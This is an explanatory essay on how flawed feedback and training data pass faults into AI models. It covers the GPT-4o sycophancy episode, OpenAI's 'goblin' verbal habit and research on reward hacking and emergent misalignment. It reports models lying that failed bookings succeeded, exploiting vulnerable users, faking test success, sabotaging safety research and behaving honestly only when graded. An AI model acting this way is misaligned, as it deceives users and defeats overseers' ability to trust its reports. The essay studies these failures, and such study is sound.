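Training on past decisions can go wrong even if every decision in the data is correct, because the data may leave out the decisions that matter. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person, and the released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge chose them. D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that people end up judging a new system on data from the system they want to improve.

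Content moderation has the same problem. Suppose a platform's software wrongly removes 1,000 posts in a month. Half of them contain an English joke that the software mistakes for a threat, and half contain a harmless Maltese expression. English speakers appeal 40% of the removals of their posts, and Maltese speakers appeal 2% of theirs. Reviewers decide every appeal correctly, and the platform trains its next model on their decisions.

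| | English joke | Maltese expression |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 500 | 500 |
| Appealed, so the platform learns of the mistake | 200 | 10 |
| Not appealed | 300 | 490 |

The training data contains 20 corrections of the English mistake for every correction of the Maltese one, although the software made both equally often. If the new model stops removing the joke but still removes the Maltese expression, successful appeals fall by 95%, from 210 to 10, while wrongful removals fall by only half.

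The platform could try to correct for this by weighting rarer appeals more heavily. If it counted each English appeal 2.5 times and each Maltese appeal 50 times, each group would contribute 500. But to set those weights, it would have to know how many wronged users never appealed, and the appeals don't contain that information. Weighting also does nothing for a group in which nobody appeals. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the original decision-makers knew. More recently, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that simple fixes don't guarantee fair treatment in areas such as lending, where a bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants.

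A more reliable solution is to have people label a random sample of all decisions, including the ones nobody contested. Pinterest did something similar when it showed some images at random to break its click loop.

Meta may face this problem now. According to heise online, which cites the Financial Times, the company trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. These reviewers see only the posts of people who complained, so a model that learned only from appeals would learn little about everyone else's posts. If a reviewer wrongly upheld a removal, the model would also learn that a harmless post breaks the rules. But appeals were only one source of training data, and Meta may have balanced them with others.

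Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that before a model makes real decisions, staff compare its judgments with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. This safeguard should expose errors the model learned from careless reviewers, but not a misunderstanding that the best reviewers share. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta presumably has few past appeals in the newly added languages, so in those languages its models must rely on what they learned from other languages. No public evidence shows that a particular fault has passed from appeals into Meta's models.

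### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

The clearest case of user ratings contributing to a fault is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had combined several changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

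A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores each reply as

Total = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user rating

where w is the weight of the ratings. A candid reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

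Once w passes about 0.29, training favors flattery. This can happen even if every rating is honest and careful, because users in this example prefer the flattering reply. The scores are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but the example shows why a modest change in the mix of rewards can reverse which behavior the model learns.

OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company then gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

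The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. A good result could mean that the model had become more helpful or better at pleasing people. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as an expert's judgment of whether the model agreed with false claims.

Some experts who tried the model for OpenAI said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. Despite their unease, OpenAI went with the favorable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

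The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, around three days after the rollout began, OpenAI had learned from its monitoring, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a detailed explanation on May 2.

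This case is good evidence that user feedback sometimes carries faults into training. Real users' ratings entered training, and OpenAI thinks they helped produce a fault in a model that hundreds of millions of people used. The case is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without the ratings.

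The case also counts against the idea that such faults stay hidden for long. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, also helped reveal it within days, perhaps because the change was sudden and extreme. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and a milder tendency to agree with people might have continued without prompting a rollback. If the tendency grew slightly each month, users would have no obvious moment to complain.

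OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery, which may please someone today and annoy them after a month. It would help less with the retailer's shoe customers, who may never find out that they could have returned their shoes. OpenAI did not say in either statement what it did with the ratings people gave the flattering version while it was online. If those ratings were used in later training, they could have rewarded the same behavior again.

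### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI also promised after the GPT-4o episode to let people choose from several default personalities. ChatGPT's later options included "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for a playful mentor enthusiastic about science. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much odder fault, caused by the reward that OpenAI used to teach this style.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking for verbal habits that might explain this. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins, and asked colleagues to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

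Metaphors about creatures were still rare enough that the increase didn't look alarming, and one about a little goblin could even be charming. OpenAI had noticed a pattern, but it didn't find the cause until after it launched GPT-5.4, when staff and users saw an even bigger increase.

This time, OpenAI sorted the mentions by the personality users had chosen. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. All other responses, 97.5% of the total, accounted for the remaining 33.3%. The rate of mentions under Nerdy, relative to the rate elsewhere, was therefore

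(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) = 26.7/0.342 ≈ 78

The model mentioned goblins about 78 times as often under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. This breakdown pointed to that personality's training, whereas the overall count showed only that the habit was spreading.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

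OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions. But the habit also spread to responses without those instructions, where mentions increased by nearly the same proportion as they did with them.

Reusing model outputs as training data could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors a playful style, some high-scoring answers contain goblins, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them mentions goblins even more readily. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

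GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the mentions immediately when they tried the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

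OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, so how long it went unnoticed is uncertain. If it began with that model, OpenAI noticed it within weeks, then took roughly four months to explain it. The second delay mattered more for contamination. Engineers could see that goblins were becoming more common, but they didn't yet know which reward to remove or which examples to filter, and they began training the next model before they found the cause.

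The goblin case is only indirect evidence about user feedback. The faulty reward came from a scorer OpenAI had set up to encourage a style, and users' ratings played no part in the account. According to OpenAI, the model wrote the recycled answers during training, so they needn't have come from conversations with customers. Users mainly helped by complaining. OpenAI didn't report training a second GPT-5.5 without the affected examples, so we can't tell how much of the habit those examples caused. Laboratory studies can make this kind of comparison.

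Still, the case shows that a fault can survive from one model to the next after its developer has noticed it. Goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because engineers could search for the word. A search for "30 days" in the retailer's data would find both the wrong answers about shoes and correct answers about products that still have a 30-day return period. Someone would have to know that the policy had changed to tell them apart.

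### What developers disclose in 2026

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the consumer chatbot developers it examined trained on users' conversations by default. Most, but not all, let people opt out.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. By default, the company does not train on data from business customers, including those that build their own products on its models. If the retailer rented its assistant from OpenAI on those terms, the wrong answers about shoes would normally stay out of OpenAI's training data. If the retailer trained its own model, as Intercom does with Fin, the wrong answers could still contaminate it.

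Anthropic lists three kinds of conversations that it may use to train its Claude models: those that users submit as feedback, those flagged for breaking its rules, and those from users who allow training. Users previously had to opt in to training, but since September 2025 Anthropic has been able to use their conversations unless they opt out, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). The change probably makes the data more representative, because few people alter default settings. Conversations submitted as feedback are still a selective sample, because users have to notice something worth reporting.

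European law now requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data. The summary must state whether they used data from people's interactions with their models and other products, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) answers "No" for interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for OpenAI's other products, and adds that the company may use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex. The "No" is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people outside OpenAI are likely to have talked to GPT-5.5 before its release, while millions had talked to earlier models in ChatGPT.

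The summary also says that GPT-5.4, the model in which OpenAI saw the bigger rise in goblins, generated some of GPT-5.5's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of generated data, so each new model can pick up habits from several older ones. GPT-6 Astra did not necessarily inherit the goblins, since OpenAI had begun filtering them out by then.

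Similarly, Google trains AI models on people's chats with its Gemini apps and on data generated by Gemini 3 models, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

These disclosures confirm that faults can enter training through user data, but not whether any have. The European template covers which products the data came from and whether it was text, images, audio or video. It doesn't cover whether the developer used conversations as ratings or as examples to imitate, what share of the training data they made up, or how the developer checked them for errors. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gives slightly more detail, reporting that OpenAI used a subset of ChatGPT conversations for fine-tuning. OpenAI told the regulator that, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it separated the conversations from users'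 accounts and filtered out some identifying information. These steps protect privacy, but such a filter wouldn't remove a wrong answer about return periods.

Many summaries are missing or vague. As of December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project by researchers in Ireland, had found 80 summaries and judged that 46 other models lacked a required summary. It gave the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

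After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had begun adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even if A/B tests looked good, to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and to try some models on volunteers first. Blocking launches over behavior problems is probably the most useful change, because the testers' unease was the only warning before the April 2025 launch. The goblin investigation gave OpenAI's researchers new tools for tracing a model's habit back to the reward that caused it.

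These changes leave gaps, since a test for sycophancy wouldn't have detected the goblin habit and a filter for creature words won't detect other verbal habits. But Pearl (2026) reports in *Be Transparent Only If Asked* that OpenAI introduced a framework in September under which it aims to publish reports of misaligned behavior sooner, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed the problem. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the goblin habit in November 2025 instead of April 2026, though it might not have considered the habit serious enough to report.

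## Can small faults in feedback teach a model serious misbehavior?

The goblin case lacked a comparison model, but in an experiment researchers can train one model on feedback with chosen faults and another on feedback without them, then compare the two. In such experiments, models have learned to lie to customers and to single out vulnerable users. It is less certain whether minor faults also lead to unrelated, more serious misbehavior, because some attempts to repeat the best-known result have succeeded and others have failed.

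### A booking agent that learns to lie

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chat assistant on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the assistant and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the assistant to write more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones, and repeated the process with the new version.

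| Setting | What the user brings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to drink, steal or gamble | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree, even with extreme views |

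In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted the error, so over several rounds the assistant stopped mentioning errors and began saying that the booking had gone through. It also learned to ask whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost every case. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

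The booking users gave a thumbs-up because they thought they had a ticket, not out of carelessness or malice. Similarly, the retailer's shoe customer closes the chat because "30 days" sounds right. But the retailer's assistant is only repeating an outdated page, while the booking agent learned to say something false because doing so earned better ratings.

### Why 2% of users is enough

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging their drinking, so the researchers made only some users exploitable and had the rest give high ratings to good advice. Background notes described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

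Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest proper advice. This still happened when the notes didn't say that the exploitable users were gullible.

An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group can have this effect.

| What the assistant does | Rating from exploitable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
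|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.692 |
| Encourages everyone's bad habits | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Encourages only exploitable users | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.704 |

If the assistant had to treat everyone alike, good advice would earn clearly higher ratings. Once it can tell users apart, it can raise its ratings from the 2% without lowering them from the others. The average rating rises from 0.692 to 0.704, so an operator watching that number would see a slight improvement.

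The retailer's refund score could produce this kind of strategic failure. If 2% of the retailer's customers were easy to exploit and one in ten of their conversations was about a refund, the assistant could mistreat 2,000 people a month, as many as the date fault affected.

### Why tests and filters missed it

The researchers gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Scores often stayed the same as before training, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users, and they did not change for the therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users. The test questions are general and lack the personal details that the model had learned to associate with an exploitable user, so they never triggered the behavior.

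Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the tests even more misleading. In the therapy setting, the models did better on the tests, but their harmful behavior barely declined, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and remove any it judged harmful. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often failed to flag as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed much of the clearly harmful material, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed. Training favored the highest-rated conversations among those the judge accepted, so it rewarded behavior that pleased exploitable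 users and that the judge did not flag.

A judge could still recognize the more obvious misbehavior if it read the model's conversations with the kinds of users the model had trained on. That supports checking random samples of production traffic, as the retailer does, or replaying them with a new model, as OpenAI does. Reading the model's reasoning would have helped less. When the researchers had the therapy model reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

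The experiment's main weakness is that it simulated all its users. The researchers call parts of the advice setting unrealistic. They cite the study by Wen and colleagues for evidence from real people, but critics have since disputed that study's training setup.

### What Meta's real users taught its chatbot

Meta ran a comparable experiment with real people. Han and colleagues trained three versions of its chatbot, changing only the weight placed on the predicted chance of a heart reaction. The training also rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users.

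| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and when training gave hearts the most weight, it sometimes did so at every turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

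The 28% increase in hearts is small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, while replies containing "bye" rose by roughly 2,100. The extra hearts may still reflect something users liked, since the model's tone also became more cheerful.

Han and colleagues report finding no lying and no targeting of vulnerable users. This is evidence that real feedback need not produce the extremes seen in the simulation, at least when other rewards counteract it. But they looked mainly at tone, length and the kinds of conversation that gained hearts, and they acknowledge that reading examples by hand misses subtler changes. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a selective failure would be most worrying.

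The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because users seldom reward a chatbot for saying no. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

### Can a harmless cheat turn into something worse?

A chatbot that says goodbye too often does little damage, so an operator could reasonably tolerate the fault unless learning such a small trick also makes the model worse in other ways.

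Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when a model trained on a narrow fault also misbehaves in unrelated areas. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 finding. Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) started with milder material than insecure code, which is already fairly harmful. It used toy conversations in which an assistant exploits a flaw in how its answer will be scored. According to the summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), models fine-tuned on these conversations also cheated on new tasks, including more realistic ones and ones that allowed more serious cheating. Some of the models, but not all, also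 became misaligned in other ways.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) indicates the size of the first effect. Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 605 of Taylor's examples mixed with harmless ones, scored 63.5 out of 100 for cheating on new tasks, compared with 20.9 for the original model. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* examines whether cheating learned on low-stakes tasks carries over to high-stakes ones, and its title indicates that it does.

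*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reported the most alarming result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents. Anthropic then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own production training, where the cheats earned full reward.

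Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' aims. The invented documents alone did not raise Anthropic's measure of misalignment, which suggests that the cheating caused the other misbehavior. Nobody is hurt when a model cheats on a practice test, so a developer could easily regard it as a minor error.

However, Anthropic's model had help from hints or documents. Yudelson and Ivanov write that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the cheats without them.

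### Mixed results when others tried

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. Average misalignment scores reached 12.8% for one small model trained on the documents, largely because of a single test in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. That model framed the colleague in 65% of attempts but misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5% of attempts on the other tests. Unlike Anthropic, they found that the documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models.

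Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the result more clearly in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, after describing the possible cheats in its instructions. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on varied programming tasks and let the models find the flaws without hints. GPT-OSS found inventive ways to cheat, at one point replacing the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also tried to cheat more often on unfamiliar tasks. But training caused essentially no increase in misbehavior on six tests from Anthropic's study. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried telling the models during training that cheating was evil, hoping they would learn to defy good instructions,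 but this made no difference.

Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think their reinforcement learning taught the models specific tricks but not a general disposition to misbehave, though they can't rule out that they trained too little or used the wrong settings. *Research note on negated reward hacking* also found no clear link between cheating and broad misalignment.

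A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post adds that several private attempts to produce the effect had failed before Anthropic's paper and were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is. The evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks is fairly strong. Whether it leads to sabotage or malice seems to depend on the model and on training details that nobody has yet identified.

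### Learning to please the grader

The standard misalignment tests may also miss a less dramatic change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when the user or developer wants something else.

They make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a compact style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

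Grader gap = how often the first copy uses the compact style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy writes compact code 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Any general preference for compact code cancels out because both copies would share it.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat and near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job, and whether it kept the promise varied with that belief.

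They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, apparently the ones from Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. On code style, the cheating GPT-OSS model had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The Kimi model changed far less. A model could therefore score near zero for sabotage and still have become much more responsive to whatever appears to earn reward.

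This matters for an operator who grades only some outputs. A model that is honest because it believes honesty is being graded may stop being honest where it expects no grading. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in deployment, and OpenAI never released these versions of o3.

### Habits that pass through unrelated data

The faults so far were visible in the training data to anyone who knew what to look for. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal,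 it sometimes says cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It generally required the teacher and student to start from the same or closely matched models. A company that trains each model on its predecessor's outputs may well meet that condition. If so, filtering out creature words might not prevent a model's preference for goblins from being passed on.

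The habit can survive several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to favor owls, then trained ten generations, each on numbers written by the one before. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, the next in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned them in 300 answers. However, the researchers chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of those models' outputs passed the filter, so these rates probably don't describe a typical chain of models.

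The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same background instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

Feedback can pass a judge's preference to a student model that never sees the judge's writing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small student model wrote lists of made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favorite animal scored them. The student received only the scores, but its own preference moved toward the judge's animal in 17 of the 48 combinations of model, animals and task tested. The researchers traced this effect to the difference between the judges' scores, because removing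 only that difference removed the effect.

The shifts were tiny. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, often without changing the student's choices. But the researchers also report that when judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's answers shifted toward the same style. They detected no transfer of animal preferences from judges from a different model family, so a developer might reduce the risk by using a judge unrelated to the model being trained.

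### Which remedies worked

Deleting bad examples from training data can fail if the search finds only some of them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, removing 151 of the 605 cheating examples left the model's cheating score unchanged, while replacing them with honest answers to the same tasks lowered it by 21 points. A retailer that finds some wrong answers about shoes in its training data may therefore do better to correct them than to delete them.

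Anthropic found inoculation prompting to be the most reliable remedy. During training, the developer tells the model that cheating is acceptable in that exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but the training is less likely to teach it that it is a bad actor in general. Anthropic has used the technique in its production training. Jose and Stastny found that it kept misalignment close to that of models that had never cheated, though they note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit.

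Inoculation has other limits. Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened its effect, and *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* suggests that more complex traits need more detailed prompts. The biggest limit for an error-tolerant deployment is that the developer has to know about the fault before training, so nobody would have inoculated a model against something as unexpected as goblins.

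Jose and Stastny tried to get around this by preparing models with 56,000 documents that portrayed cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The prepared models spoke well of cheating, but after learning to cheat, they became more misaligned than unprepared models. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the prepared models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 and the others between 0.25 and 0.36.

Adding good examples to the training data can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% when asked to answer in a format that resembled code. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the bad examples left similar hidden misalignment. The researchers also found that inoculation prompts could act as triggers, though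 less so when the training examples came from the model itself.

The safest course is to prevent the cheat from earning a reward, though this also requires someone to notice the flaws that allow it. When Jose and Stastny repaired the flaws in their programming tasks, training no longer produced the rise in misalignment.

### How much contamination does it take?

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few cheats go unnoticed. They collected solutions to number puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed an automatic test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test so that it always succeeded. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on that same test.

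When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on the contaminated solutions before applying the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B then cheated on 96% of puzzles, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. The fine-tuning introduced the trick, which the flawed reward then made dominant.

The share of bad examples seemed to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after the original training, but about 80% of the time after training on a smaller set in which 100 of 2,000 solutions were cheats.

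Contamination of around 1% is plausible for the retailer. If it trains only on the 500,000 conversations a month that its software records as resolved, and all 4,000 customers who heard the wrong return period left without complaint, their conversations would make up 0.8% of the data. The comparison is imperfect because rewriting a test earns full reward on every puzzle, so reinforcement learning strongly reinforces that trick, whereas "30 days" is useful only when someone asks about returns. The retailer should worry more about a habit that can earn reward in any conversation, such as telling customers that a problem has been fixed.

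Most of these experiments also made the fault far easier to learn than in ordinary use. The booking tool failed every time, and the programming tasks offered cheats that worked repeatedly. Many of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. The exceptions are Anthropic's production tasks, OpenAI's o3 and Meta's test on real users. Of these, only Meta's test involved feedback from a deployment. Nobody has published an experiment that traces a naturally occurring fault from customers' ratings into a new model and checks whether that model behaves worse in unrelated ways.
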